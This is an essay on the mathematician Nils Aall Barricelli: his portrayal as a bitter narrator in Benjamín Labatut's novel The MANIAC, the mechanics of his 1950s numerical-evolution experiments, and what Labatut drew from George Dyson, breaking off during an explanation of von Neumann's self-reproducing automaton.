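# Nils Aall Barricelli and Digital Life in Benjamín Labatut's The MANIAC

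## Barricelli's chapter in The MANIAC

Nils Aall Barricelli (1912–1993) was a Norwegian-Italian mathematician who in 1953 used one of the first electronic computers to breed patterns of numbers that copied themselves, mutated and preyed on one another. This was an early piece of artificial life, the study of lifelike processes such as evolution in computers or other artificial systems. The field got its name only in the 1980s and apparently developed without much knowledge of him. *Meet the Father of Digital Life* (Nautilus, 2014) reports that Mark Bedau, editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, said he had never heard of Barricelli. Many more people have since read about him in *The MANIAC* (2023), a novel by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut. He is one of the book's narrators of the life of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the computer Barricelli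 used.

Labatut, born in Rotterdam and raised in The Hague and Santiago, made his name with *When We Cease to Understand the World*, a book of half-invented stories about real scientists. He wrote *The MANIAC* in English and calls it "a work of fiction based on fact", a phrase quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider*. It has three parts. The first tells in the third person how the Austrian physicist Paul Ehrenfest, in despair at quantum mechanics and the rise of the Nazis, killed his disabled son and himself in 1933. The second, by far the longest, is about von Neumann. The last part returns to the third person to describe the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

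Von Neumann never speaks for himself in the middle part. His mother, wives, daughter and colleagues take turns talking about him in monologues that Labatut invented. In *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, the critic Dalva says there are fourteen narrators, all real people; in *Jugar con fuego*, the Chilean scholar Rojo (2024) counts seventeen. In an interview for Publishers Weekly's *Benjamín Labatut at the Limit of Thought* (2023), Labatut called them "ghosts speaking around the grave". He told Dalva that von Neumann doesn't get a turn because a single narrator has too much authority, and because "monsters and gods should not be given a voice."

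These monologues fall into three divisions, and Fasano (2025) lists the division titles in *La magia della scienza*. "The Limits of Logic" covers von Neumann's youth and the crisis in the foundations of mathematics, and "The Delicate Balance of Terror" covers the atomic bomb, game theory and the computer. Barricelli speaks in the last, "Ghosts in the Machine", right after the biologist Sydney Brenner. Brenner sets out von Neumann's contribution to biology by explaining his self-reproducing automaton, a theoretical machine that builds a copy of itself from a coded description. Barricelli, a much less distinguished scientist than Brenner, then disputes von Neumann's credit for that contribution.

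The chapter's position also matters because Labatut tends to add invention as he goes. In an author's note to *When We Cease to Understand the World*, he warns that the amount of fiction grows from beginning to end, and The New York Review of Books' *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (2025) identifies this "graduated introduction of fiction" as what is special about his approach. Dalva found several invented leaps in the late pages of the von Neumann part of *The MANIAC*, and Barricelli's monologue is in the last division of that part.

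### The man and the computer

The historical Barricelli studied mathematics and physics under Enrico Fermi at the University of Rome, and moved to Norway in 1936 with his divorced mother and younger sister. In 1946 he submitted a 500-page doctoral thesis on the statistics of climate variation. According to Nautilus, the committee told him to cut it to a tenth of that length, and he gave up the degree instead. By 1951 he was a 39-year-old assistant professor in Oslo, applying for a Fulbright grant to do "numerical experiments by means of great calculating machines" on the early evolution of species. A visa problem delayed him, and he reached the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton early in 1953. The economist Ragnar Frisch had written to von Neumann that Barricelli was not always systematic but had interesting ideas. Barricelli came back to the Institute in 1954 and 1956, unpaid and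 living on his own money, and later worked at several American universities before returning to Oslo.

He wanted to use the machine to test symbiogenesis, the theory that complex organisms arise when simpler self-reproducing ones join together. Most biologists of the time held that new species came from small mutations selected by competition. Barricelli thought this left out the first step, and complained in 1954 that Darwin's theory "does not say why living organisms exist." In his version, virus-like "proto-genes" joined to form chromosomes, chromosomes and other partnerships joined to form the organs of cells, and so on up to whole organisms, with each member depending on the others. The idea sounded odder then than it does now. In the 1960s, the biologist Lynn Margulis argued that partnerships between bacteria had produced new lines of cells. Barricelli had begun by working out his models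 on paper, which was far too slow.

The IAS machine, built at the Institute under von Neumann, looked to the Nautilus reporter like a cross between a loom and an internal combustion engine. Its memory consisted of 40 cathode-ray tubes. An electron beam wrote a 32-by-32 grid of charged spots on the end of each tube, and each spot stood for one binary digit. The whole memory held 40,960 digits, or about five kilobytes. The machine calculated weather forecasts by day, and a group from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos used it for nuclear work at night, so Barricelli had to find hours in between.

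Labatut calls this computer the MANIAC, a name that historically belonged to a related machine at Los Alamos, and the novel's account focuses mainly on its military work. In the summary given by Falltide's *Beyond the Limits of Human Reason*, the machine runs for two months without a break and processes more than a million punched cards to find out whether a thermonuclear reaction will work, then prints "YES". The first hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. Four months later, on 3 March 1953, Barricelli made his first entry in the machine's logbook, headed "Symbiogenesis problem".

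### What the monologue contains

Barricelli's monologue begins, "I'm not a madman even though they've called me one many times", in the passage quoted in The Millions' *The Truthful Distortions of ‘The MANIAC’* (2024). He insists that he never lost his wits in all his troubled years, but then concedes that he could have gone mad "because I know madness."

In the novel, Barricelli wants to find out whether something like biological evolution could take place in an artificial universe. Rojo quotes a sentence saying this from the Spanish edition but attributes it to Julian Bigelow, whom he calls a mad biologist. This appears to be a mistake, because Bigelow was the engineer who built the IAS machine, and the sentence matches almost word for word the real Barricelli's announcement of his own experiments.

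Barricelli and von Neumann are on good terms before they quarrel, and readers have posted extracts from this part of the novel to Goodreads' *The Maniac Quotes*. One extract doesn't name its speaker, but he refers to "my thesis on symbiogenesis", which identifies him as Barricelli. After he explains this thesis, he and von Neumann talk more freely, and von Neumann asks whether he has heard of Turing's oracle machines. Barricelli has. He later comes to regard the question as a test, and he is still pleased to have passed it.

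He then explains that Alan Turing knew ordinary computers, which follow instructions one at a time, can never solve certain problems, and so imagined one that could make "the machine equivalent of a wild guess", like the Sibyl in her drunken trance. The oracle Turing actually proposed is an imaginary device that supplies the correct answer, not a guess, to a question no ordinary computer can settle. Turing left its workings unexplained. It is hard to tell whether the mistake is Labatut's own or one he deliberately gave his narrator. The idea of a computer that guesses does suit Barricelli, who drew the starting numbers for his experiments from a shuffled pack of cards.

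The prophetess seems to return in a quotation in The American's *The Maniac*, which doesn't name the speaker. The speaker credits a sudden glimpse of the future to a new deity and adds, "my pythoness was a computer." (The pythoness was the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi.) The image fits Barricelli better than any of the other narrators, but attributing the quotation to him is a guess.

Falltide gives the fullest outline of the experiments. The creatures are strings of numbers that mutate, die and procreate under the rules of the simulation. Some become predators and others parasites. Early in the work, von Neumann falls out with Barricelli, for reasons Falltide leaves unclear, and withdraws his permission to use the machine.

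The rest of the monologue is a grievance against von Neumann. In the Spanish edition, as Rojo quotes it, Barricelli cries "¡Robó mis ideas!" ("He stole my ideas!"). Hedgecock's review *Jousting with armageddon* reports that he calls von Neumann a "scoundrel", and Plough's review *Maniacal Visions* (2023) presents him as a "tortured rival" brooding over von Neumann's careless success. This is the novel's portrayal; the historian George Dyson, who has written about the real Barricelli at length, says only that he suspects the two did not get along.

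In the monologue, the narrator asks von Neumann how he means to combine his work on computation and self-replicating machines with his new interest in the brain. "Cavemen created the gods," von Neumann replies. "I see no reason why we shouldn't do the same." In the extract on Goodreads, the speaker is clearly von Neumann, and the narrator still shudders when anything recalls "his detested name". The American identifies the narrator as Barricelli, which fits the hatred. Although the line comes from a novel, a reviewer in the student newspaper Old Gold & Black introduces it with the words "Von Neumann once said", as if it came from the historical record.

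### The voice, and how far to believe it

The reviewer for The Millions thinks this may be the most mannered testimony in the book and says the first paragraph "could be straight out of Edgar Allan Poe." The obvious model is "The Tell-Tale Heart" (1843), whose narrator also starts by insisting that he is sane. He offers as proof how calmly he can tell the story of murdering an old man because of the look of the man's eye. Readers take his denial as a symptom of madness. By borrowing the device, Labatut warns readers to be careful with Barricelli before he makes any claims about science.

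Surviving accounts of how the real Barricelli talked don't resemble Poe. According to Nautilus, he would exclaim "Absolut!" when he agreed and "Scandaloos!" when he did not, and colleagues sometimes had trouble following his accent. Richard Goodman, a microbiologist who befriended him in the 1960s, recalled that Barricelli once barged in on a colleague of Goodman's who had never met him and, without introducing himself, began a stream of technical talk about the genetics of viruses. The man in these accounts is comic and rather likeable, and the Gothic gloom in the chapter mostly comes from Labatut.

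A common complaint about *The MANIAC* is that its narrators all sound alike. The reviewer in Totally Dublin's *Book Review* (2023) says they "almost all sound like Labatut", and names Barricelli as the one voice that clearly differs in style. Fasano quotes two Chilean critics who are harsher. Marcela Aguilar considers the voices sketches and stereotypes, while Ricardo Vivallo cannot tell them apart and finds their picture of von Neumann uniform and free of contradictions. Hedgecock disagrees and thinks the voices are cleverly differentiated.

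Barricelli is the best evidence against Vivallo, since he flatly contradicts von Neumann's admirers. But he is only partly an exception, because the narrators really are uniform in recognizing von Neumann's genius. Although Barricelli is his enemy, he too says that von Neumann's questions revealed "the quality of his thinking", and he treasures the memory of having answered one.

Reviewers differ on how to treat Barricelli's accusations. Dalva lists him with the mathematicians Georg Cantor and Kurt Gödel as geniuses who "descend into madness", and so rejects the first thing he says. Totally Dublin calls the experiments a breakthrough "whose influence von Neumann never acknowledged", which assumes the influence Barricelli is trying to prove. The student reviewer includes the line about the gods but doesn't mention that Barricelli is the one reporting it. This seems the worst of the three mistakes,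 because the book's only source for the blasphemous boast is Barricelli, who has every motive to remember it at its most arrogant.

Some of Barricelli's claims depend more on his character than others do. His published papers can settle whether the numbers reproduced, mutated and became parasites, regardless of his bitterness. But in the novel, his accusation of theft against von Neumann rests on his word, and von Neumann cannot answer because Labatut chose not to let him speak. A reader could mistake this silence, which is only part of the book's design, for a sign of guilt.

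The real Barricelli could not object to the words put in his mouth, because he had been dead for thirty years when the book came out. Dalva did ask another of the narrators, von Neumann's daughter Marina von Neumann Whitman, about her chapter. She was startled that Labatut knew of a piece of graph paper she had carried in her pocket as a girl, but she said that she would never have used the word "hubby", which he had given her. Her chapter combines sound research with invented speech, and there is no reason to think Barricelli's is different.

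Barricelli gets some support from another of the novel's narrators. Near the end of von Neumann's story, the physicist Eugene Wigner, his friend since boyhood, describes the self-reproducing machines that von Neumann foresaw. In a passage that Rojo quotes, Wigner says they would not need metal bodies and could live and develop inside a world very like the one Barricelli had conceived. Wigner is the steadiest of the narrators and bears von Neumann no grudge, so his mention of Barricelli counts for more than Barricelli's own protests. It shows that Barricelli's and von Neumann's ideas were similar, but not that either man took anything from the other.

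## How Barricelli's numerical organisms worked

Barricelli published his results in four main papers, dated 1954, 1957, 1962 and 1963. The first appeared in Italian in *Methodos*, a Milan journal that closed ten years later, and few people could get hold of it. An English translation became freely available only in October 2026 (Taylor 2026, *News archive*). In an accompanying essay, *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, Taylor and Bianchi (2026) call the 1954 paper, to the best of their knowledge, the first publication on experiments in computational evolution and artificial life. The rules and the main Princeton results are easiest to follow in the 1962 paper, *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories*.

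### Numbers that multiply alone

Barricelli reasoned that if evolution needs only reproduction, hereditary change and selection, it should work on anything with those properties, including numbers. His first system, on squared paper, gave numbers these properties. A positive number m stayed in its column in the next row and was also copied m squares to the right. Negative numbers were copied to the left in the same way. When different numbers fell into one square, he added them and subtracted the number above, which usually produced a new number that counted as a mutation.

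Some numbers spread and others died out, so there was selection. But Barricelli wrote that the survivors "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers." Selection can only pick the best from a small set of numbers, and mutation doesn't make them more complex, since a 7 that mutates into a 4 is still a single number.

Barricelli thought that real genes were in the same position, since most of those then known came in only two variants. But if n such genes join to form one organism, there are 2ⁿ possible organisms, which is 1,024 for ten genes and an astronomical number for several thousand. So he built symbiogenesis into the program through a rule that let numbers reproduce only in the presence of other numbers.

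### The copying rule

The Princeton version ran on a ring of 512 cells. Each cell was empty or held a gene, a whole number stored in eight binary digits, so one generation took up a tenth of the machine's memory. Nautilus gives the range of genes as −18 to 18. A footnote in Taylor and Dorin's *From Idea to Reality* (2020) gives −40 to 40, citing the computer project's 1954 report. Eight binary digits can hold either range, and the range may have changed between runs. Barricelli drew the starting genes from shuffled playing cards, as Dyson recounts in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997).

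To make the next generation, the program takes each gene in turn. A gene n at position a moves to position a + n. If that position holds a different gene m in the current generation, the program puts a second n at a + m. If a + m also holds a different gene, the process repeats with that gene's value, still counting from a. It stops when n reaches a cell that is empty in the current generation or comes to the same place twice. The original gene does not stay at a. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Nils Barricelli* reprints a short program that uses the same loop, written by Alex Bell, who worked with Barricelli on computer chess.

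A small case can be worked by hand. Put a 2 at position 0 and a −1 at position 2. The 2 goes to position 2, which currently holds the −1, so a second 2 goes to 0 + (−1), or position −1 (cell 511 on the ring). That cell is empty and the copying stops. The −1 goes to position 1, also empty, and gets no second copy. Repeating the procedure gives these rows:

| Generation | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
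|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | | 2 | | −1 | | | | |
| 1 | | | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | | |
| 2 | | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | 2 | | |
| 3 | 2 | | −1 | 2 | | | 2 | | | 2 |

Each generation has one more 2 than the last, but there is never more than one −1. The 2 multiplies because the −1 is next to it, while the −1 only moves. Without the −1, a lone 2 would move two cells to the right in each generation without multiplying. A group of 2s wouldn't multiply either, because a gene gets no extra copy from meeting another gene with the same number.

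Some pairs of genes help each other reproduce. If a 1 starts at position 0 and a −1 at position 1, the 1 goes to position 1, meets the −1, and gets a second copy at position −1. The −1 goes to position 0, meets the 1, and gets a second copy at position 2. The next row is 1, −1, 1, −1, which is two copies of the original pair, and the row after that has three. This pair is about the smallest possible numerical organism. Barricelli's term was "symbioorganism", meaning a group of different genes that reproduces as a group because its members help one another to be copied.

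The same rule allows parasitism, because it doesn't require help to be mutual. In one run Barricelli filled the first row with 1s, −1s and blanks by tossing two coins, and several organisms formed, including the pair 1, −1. Another organism from that run lost its genes one by one when he placed it in an empty world, but when he sowed it among copies of the pair, it reproduced normally and the pair gradually disappeared.

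### Collisions and mutation

Copies of different genes often arrive in the same cell. Barricelli, who called his rules norms, had a second set for these collisions. If the arriving genes are identical, one remains. The list below follows *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026), a report on rebuilding the system. "Above" means the same position in the previous generation.

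| Norm | What the cell holds after different genes collide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| A | If the cell above is empty: the distance between the nearest genes to its left and right, positive if they have the same sign and negative if not. Otherwise nothing |
| B | As in A, with the distance reduced by one |
| C | If the cell above is empty: the nearest gene on the left minus the nearest on the right. Otherwise nothing |
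| D | 2h − g, where g is the gene above and h is the gene g cells away on either side, provided both sides match. Otherwise nothing |

In one of Barricelli's illustrations of norm A, a 3 and a −4 collide below an empty cell. The nearest genes on either side of that cell are both positive and five cells apart, so the collision produces a 5. Of the five norms, only norm 0 can never produce a new gene. None of them involves chance, so the first row, set by the cards, determined every later row. Barricelli had also tried random mutations in earlier experiments, with comparable results.

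Even under norm 0, a scatter of 5s, 1s and −3s settled within a few generations into a repeating pattern: 5, −3, 1, −3, blank, −3, 1, blank. Applying the copying rule to a row filled with this pattern gives the same row shifted five cells to the right, with no collisions between different genes. The organism is perfectly stable, which turned out to be a problem for an experiment on evolution.

### The Princeton runs

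Barricelli ran the system on the IAS machine in 1953, 1954 and 1956. Primitive parasites, often single genes, overran the first worlds. The copying rule favours such genes because a gene that lands among many different neighbours can get several copies in one generation. In one of Barricelli's diagrams, a gene with the value 4 gets three copies. The extra copies then collide with the host's genes. According to Nautilus, Barricelli usually saw at most a few hereditary changes before everything collapsed.

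Barricelli dealt with parasites by changing the copying norm so that they could reproduce only once per generation, which allowed more complex organisms to keep up with them. In a passage from the 1957 paper, quoted by Dyson, he adds that a dangerous one-gene parasite might under these conditions become "a harmless or useful symbiotic gene".

Barricelli called the second difficulty "organized homogeneity". Within a few hundred generations, one primitive organism would fill the whole ring. New genes come only from collisions, and a uniform pattern like the eight-cell one has none, so evolution then stopped for good. Changing the collision norm for the whole world usually led to a different organism taking over. Sometimes it led to "disorganized homogeneity", apparently because the last survivor had been a parasite and had starved. New organisms still appeared by chance in the disorder, but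 something always destroyed them quickly, and Barricelli did not fully understand why.

Barricelli overcame both kinds of homogeneity by making the world less uniform. He gave different stretches of the ring different collision norms, so a pattern that did well in one region faced different conditions at the border. He also ran several universes in parallel, with slightly different copying norms, and every 200 or 500 generations he exchanged segments of 50 to 100 consecutive numbers between two of them. When one universe had become uniform, the imported segment caused new collisions.

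With these changes, runs lasted more than 5,000 generations. In the best documented one, from 1956, a single species filled the ring by generation 600 but went on evolving. At generation 1,100 the world became almost entirely disordered. The species either survived in one small area or came back in an exchange, and Barricelli couldn't tell which. Its descendants grew more complex, and after generation 1,800 they acquired a repeating pattern 72 genes long, after which evolution slowed.

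Barricelli tested whether later organisms were better than earlier ones by putting both in the same ring. The form from generation 5,000 wiped out its relative from generation 1,800 in fewer than 30 generations. In another species, the form from generation 4,000 replaced the one from generation 2,500 in 35 generations. These contests are the best evidence in the paper that the organisms improved rather than merely changed, but Barricelli describes only three, all under the norms in which the winners had evolved.

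The second of those species was a merger of two others, with their genes in alternate cells, so symbiogenesis had occurred between whole organisms as well as between genes. It did well for a long time, then lost to one of its two parent species. Merging therefore did not guarantee success, but this does not refute Barricelli's theory, since the winner was also a partnership of genes.

Crossing is the exchange of genes between two organisms, comparable to sexual recombination. Barricelli set the organism 9, −11, 1, −7 to the left of 5, −11, 1, −3 and got a new organism, 5, −11, 1, −7. When he swapped the parents' positions, he got 9, −11, 1, −3. The exchange works because the pattern repeats every four cells, and 9 and 5 differ by four, as do −7 and −3. Either gene of each pair therefore lands at the same point in the pattern.

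In the Princeton runs, most of the new varieties that spread came from crossing, although mutations, most of them harmful, were far more frequent. Barricelli's explanation was that a well-adapted organism may get worse with any single change and improve only if at least two genes change together, which crossing can do in one step.

He also tested self-repair by randomly deleting a large share of the genes in a row of about five copies of one organism. The original pattern returned within a few generations. None of the damaged copies could have recovered alone, but neighbours supplied one another's missing genes, and having more neighbours made repair more likely to succeed. Sometimes the repair was incomplete, and the organism survived as a mutant.

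Barricelli acknowledged that the reasons for his failures and successes were "not yet sufficiently understood". When he later tried the method with other combinations of norms, it was more likely to fail than succeed. The long runs therefore show that evolution of this kind can happen in a computer, but they are much weaker evidence that it happens easily.

### Teaching the numbers a game

Dyson quotes Barricelli's remark about "plain numbers" when discussing the Princeton organisms, but Barricelli had made it about the earlier numbers that multiplied alone. It does fit the Princeton organisms in one respect, because they consisted only of genes, with no body and nothing to do except get copied. To address this, Barricelli gave the genes "some toy bricks to play with" (quoted by Ashford and colleagues).

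The new experiments ran on an IBM 704 in 1959 and 1960, in worlds of 3,072 cells. When genes from two organisms competed for a cell, the organisms now played Tac-Tix, and the winner got the cell. Tac-Tix, a game by the Danish inventor Piet Hein, is related to Nim, and its two players take turns removing counters from a six-by-six board. Taylor and Dorin explain that the program read a particular stretch of sixteen numbers in each organism as its strategy, which it built when a game began and deleted afterwards to save memory. A gene now had an effect beyond its own copying, somewhat as a biological gene specifies a protein.

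Barricelli measured skill by the number of correct final decisions the winner made. Human novices scored 1 or 2 in their first five games. He estimated that his organisms' average would pass 1 after about 10,000 generations, or 80 hours on the IBM 704. The share of organisms with any skill rose in several of the 1960 runs, but not all. In one run, a parasite appeared that had no effective strategy of its own; it depended on its host to win games and disrupted the host's progress. In 1963, on the much larger Atlas computer in Manchester, the average briefly passed 1 and then improved no further. Barricelli blamed limits on machine time and on the number of instructions each organism could use.

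Another possible reason is that a game fixed in advance restricts what can evolve, since the game doesn't evolve along with the players. Taylor and Dorin cite this objection from the media scholar Alexander Galloway. Barricelli seems to have recognized the problem. In his last paper on the subject, in 1987, he suggested letting organisms evolve structures such as membranes that would let them control their surroundings under the ordinary rules of their world. He was 75 and left the programming to others.

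### Whether they were alive

Barricelli opens the 1962 paper by warning against reading too much into its vocabulary. Numerical organisms "are not living", he writes, at least in the usual sense, and words such as "mutation" and "parasite" stand for mathematical concepts that only resemble the biological ones. In the conclusion, however, he says it makes no sense to ask whether the organisms are alive until somebody defines "living" clearly. He prefers to ask whether living beings are symbioorganisms, and if so of what kind.

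He was just as firm that he had not built a simulation: "They are not models, not any more than living organisms are models." He thought the numbers really did reproduce and evolve, whatever one called them. Cabinet's *Creative Evolution* describes him as considering them "true organisms," which is right if "organism" has his technical meaning, a self-reproducing structure formed by symbiosis, but overstates his view if it suggests that he thought he had created life.

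### Rebuilding the system

Barricelli's evidence is mainly a few printed runs and his descriptions of many more, so it helps that other people can now repeat the runs. For the translation project, Taylor rewrote the 1954 simulation in C++ to reproduce the paper's figures. *Barricelli translation and commentary submitted* (Taylor, 2026) links to the code and the new figures.

Ashford and colleagues describe *Evolving Symbiosis*, from March 2026, as the product of one week's group work at a workshop in Copenhagen, not a proper scientific paper. In one set of runs, they placed ten random numbers in the middle of a ring of 256 cells and followed it for 512 generations under norm 0. Rings that started sparse, like these, filled up gradually, while crowded ones collapsed at first and then regrew. Repeating patterns formed and spread, as Barricelli had said. They also formed in a two-dimensional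 version, in which each gene is a pair of numbers giving a direction. Barricelli had speculated about such a version but apparently never built one.

This supports his claims that numerical organisms arise spontaneously and reproduce. His other claims are still largely untested. Norm 0 allows no mutation, so these runs cannot show long-term evolution. The group also did not track individual organisms, which is necessary for comparing crossing with mutation. For self-repair, the report only proposes sending a stray number into an organism and counting how often the organism survives.

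The same group goes further in the abstract of a second paper, *Symbiogenesis* (Ashford, Sakallioglu and colleagues, 2026), writing that their results confirm that symbiotic interaction, and not replication or mutation alone, both starts the emergence of self-replicating structures and sustains open-ended evolution. The experiments in *Evolving Symbiosis* do not establish that much. The clearest comparison there uses strands of four symbols modelled on DNA, an idea Barricelli had sketched. In 50 runs of each kind, long sequences often recurred when strands could pair up and split, and rarely when they could only grow at one end. But strands that only grow do not reproduce. A test of Barricelli's central claim would have to compare the pairing strands with strands that reproduce without partners, as the numbers did in his first system on squared paper.

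## What Labatut took from George Dyson and what he changed

Barricelli owes much of his modern reputation to George Dyson, a historian of technology whose father, the physicist Freeman Dyson, worked at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS). Dyson wrote about Barricelli first in *Darwin Among the Machines*, then in *Barricelli's Universe*, an article for the magazine *Make*, and in *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), his history of the IAS machine. Labatut reportedly told The Globe and Mail in October 2023 that *Turing's Cathedral* inspired him to write *The MANIAC*. Booktrek's *Factual fiction* (2025), a blog post that checks parts of the novel against the record, says the novel lists its sources at the end. The post names *Turing's Cathedral* as one of the histories a reader would have to study closely to catch the novel's departures from fact.

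The novel's wording also points to Dyson. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson writes that "the most destructive and the most constructive of human inventions" appeared together, and that this was no coincidence. The novel's Richard Feynman, in a passage quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, finds it scary that "the most creative and most destructive human inventions arose at exactly the same time." Both mean the computer and the nuclear bomb. Dyson adds that only the collective intelligence of computers could save people from the weapons computers had helped them invent. Labatut leaves out this hope, and his Feynman instead traces much of modern technology to "one man's monomania" and the need to find out whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

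Labatut also gave a historian's reflection from 2012 to a physicist who had worked on the bomb. He seems to make a habit of giving one person's words to another. Booktrek compares two versions of von Neumann's remark about why Hungary produced so many great scientists. In William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalls the remark, while in the novel Wigner does, in much the same words. So a line in Barricelli's monologue can come from a real person other than Barricelli.

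### Dyson's Barricelli

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Dyson introduces Barricelli in a discussion of the origin of life. He begins with his father's hypothesis that life started twice, once with creatures that had a metabolism but could not copy themselves exactly, and once with molecules that could copy themselves but had no metabolism. He then quotes the engineer Julian Bigelow, who recalls that the IAS machine ran a thermonuclear calculation day and night for about 60 days in the summer of 1951. Bigelow concludes, "So it had come alive." Dyson next presents Barricelli as the man who used the same machine to produce something lifelike while others were using it to design weapons.

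Dyson writes as an advocate for Barricelli. He compares the experiments to Galileo's first telescope, which was less powerful than half a pair of cheap binoculars, and points out that the Venetian Senate doubled Galileo's salary. Introducing an extract from the book, he says Barricelli's work "has not received the attention or recognition it deserves."

*Turing's Cathedral* turns the material into a scene. At 10:38 p.m. on 3 March 1953, in a one-storey brick building at the end of Olden Lane, Barricelli "inoculated" a five-kilobyte universe with numbers drawn from a shuffled pack of cards. In *An Artificially Created Universe*, an extract from the book, Dyson adds that the whole world then had 53 kilobytes of high-speed memory. He tells the birth of computing as a creation myth in which "computers arose from the mud, and code fell from the sky." He had already written in 1997 that Barricelli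 "played God, on a very small scale." The article in *Make* opens with a line from Genesis about the fifth day, when God fills the sea and the air with living creatures.

Dyson's account was already dramatic. It included a precise hour, a pack of cards, a forgotten genius and a good deal of scripture. Some of what looks like Labatut's embellishment came from Dyson.

### What the monologue keeps and changes

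| Detail | In the historical accounts | In the novel | What Labatut did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether evolution can happen in "an artificially created universe" | Almost the same sentence | Took it over |
| Creatures | Numbers that reproduce, mutate and become parasites | The same, with predators as well | Took them over |
| Religion | The historian's metaphors | Beliefs that the characters hold | Heightened it |
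| Barricelli's mind | Eccentric and uncompromising | Haunted by madness | Heightened it |
| Obscurity | Owed to his temperament and von Neumann's apparent indifference | Owed to an enemy | Heightened it |
| Use of the machine | Return visits in 1954 and 1956 | Von Neumann withdraws permission | Apparently invented the ban |
| Theft | No known accusation | "He stole my ideas!" | Apparently invented it |

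The sentence about the artificial universe probably came through Dyson, who quotes Barricelli's announcement directly after the scene with the cards.

The narrator's mistaken belief that Turing's oracle machines guess may also come from Dyson. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson describes these machines as following logical steps for a while, "with intuition bridging the intervening gaps". He later likens them to an internet search engine, which follows fixed rules except where people make unpredictable choices about what to click. The narrator's phrase "the machine equivalent of a wild guess" is close to these descriptions. If Labatut did rely on them, we can't infer much from the error about how he wanted readers to judge his narrator.

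Another passage in Dyson resembles the grudging praise in the monologue, where Barricelli says von Neumann's questions revealed the quality of his thinking. Jack Rosenberg, an engineer on the IAS machine, told Dyson that von Neumann met each engineer about once a week and that every question he asked was "precisely the best one" given what he had learned so far. Rosenberg also found von Neumann a difficult employer. The resemblance could be a coincidence, since nearly everyone who met von Neumann said something similar.

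Labatut changes the religious language more. Dyson mentions God in his own jokes and comparisons, and nobody in his story worships anything. In the novel, von Neumann proposes to make gods as the cavemen did, in a conversation that Labatut seems to have invented. The American quotes a speaker, probably Barricelli, who calls the computer a deity that people now "worship before with bowed heads".

Labatut also made Barricelli gloomier. Dyson quotes the real man's advice on running an artificial universe, which was to "make life difficult but not impossible", with difficulties that are "various and serious but not too serious". This is practical, drily humorous advice about adjusting the norms, and it is hard to imagine the narrator of the monologue giving it. Dyson told Nautilus that Barricelli was "a brilliant, eccentric genius", and the magazine's article has plenty of stories about Barricelli's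 oddity but none about mental illness.

The novel's Barricelli speaks of "my thesis on symbiogenesis", which simplifies the idea's origins. The Russian botanist Konstantin Merezhkovsky proposed and named the theory in 1909, as Dyson explains, and Boris Kozo-Polyansky expanded it in 1924. The American biologist Edmund B. Wilson dismissed it as "an entertaining fantasy". Barricelli extended the theory from cells to self-reproducing things of any kind, including numbers. "My thesis" may refer only to that version, but the novel's Barricelli doesn't mention Merezhkovsky, even though he accuses someone else of stealing ideas.

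### The quarrel

In the novel, the break with von Neumann ends the experiments. The Morning Star's reviewer calls the break a "schism", and Falltide says the project "didn't get very far" before von Neumann took the machine away. The real project lasted ten years. Barricelli used the IAS machine in three separate years, then moved to larger computers and was still running experiments on them in 1963, six years after von Neumann's death.

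There is very little evidence about how von Neumann and Barricelli got on. Ragnar Frisch wrote to von Neumann that he hoped von Neumann would find Barricelli "an interesting person to talk with". This suggests that von Neumann's opinion of the visitor mattered, but it doesn't show whether the two ever talked. Dyson told Nautilus that he suspects they did not hit it off. The reporter then adds that von Neumann "appears to have ignored Barricelli". Dyson accepts this in his reply and calls it "sort of fatal" to Barricelli's reputation, since people regarded von Neumann as the founder of the field.

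A suspicion and an impression, both from 2014, are weak evidence of a feud in 1953. Indifference to Barricelli's ideas would also make it less likely that von Neumann stole them, since he would have had to listen to them first.

The return visits are better evidence. Von Neumann had founded the computer project and was very influential at the Institute, so Barricelli could hardly have come back and used the machine again in 1954 if von Neumann had been determined to keep him out. The 1956 visit counts for less, because by then von Neumann was on the Atomic Energy Commission in Washington and seriously ill. Von Neumann could have refused Barricelli time for a few weeks without leaving any trace, but he did not impose a ban that ended Barricelli's project. Barricelli was unpaid on these visits, as one would expect if the Institute tolerated him but nobody championed him.

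Nautilus, also drawing on Dyson, attributes Barricelli's obscurity partly to his being uncompromising and "not a team player", which isolated him from other academics. He gave up a doctorate because he would not shorten his thesis, and that temperament was enough to make his career difficult. Labatut also makes von Neumann his enemy, which makes for a better monologue and gives the novel a hostile witness among the many people who admire von Neumann.

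### Two ideas of self-reproduction

The rivalry does rest on a real intellectual difference. Von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Ordinary machine tools are more complicated than the things they make, which suggests that complexity must decline with each generation, yet living things avoid this decline.

He started from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if someone gives it a coded description of that machine. Turing's machines only write symbols on a tape. What he needed, von Neumann said in a passage Dyson quotes, was "an automaton whose output is other automata." In a lecture in 1948 he outlined one with three parts:

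- A is a constructor. It reads the coded description of a machine and builds that machine from a supply of loose components.
- B is a copier. It duplicates any description without carrying out the instructions in it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and sets it free.

Call the three parts together D, and write φ(D) for the coded description of D. When D receives φ(D), it builds a second D and gives it a second φ(D):

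D + φ(D) → D + φ(D) and D + φ(D)

There are now two complete machines, and each can do the same. This works because the description is used twice, first as instructions to carry out and then as a pattern to copy. If the machine only followed the description as instructions, the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, without end. B avoids this problem by copying whatever is on the tape.

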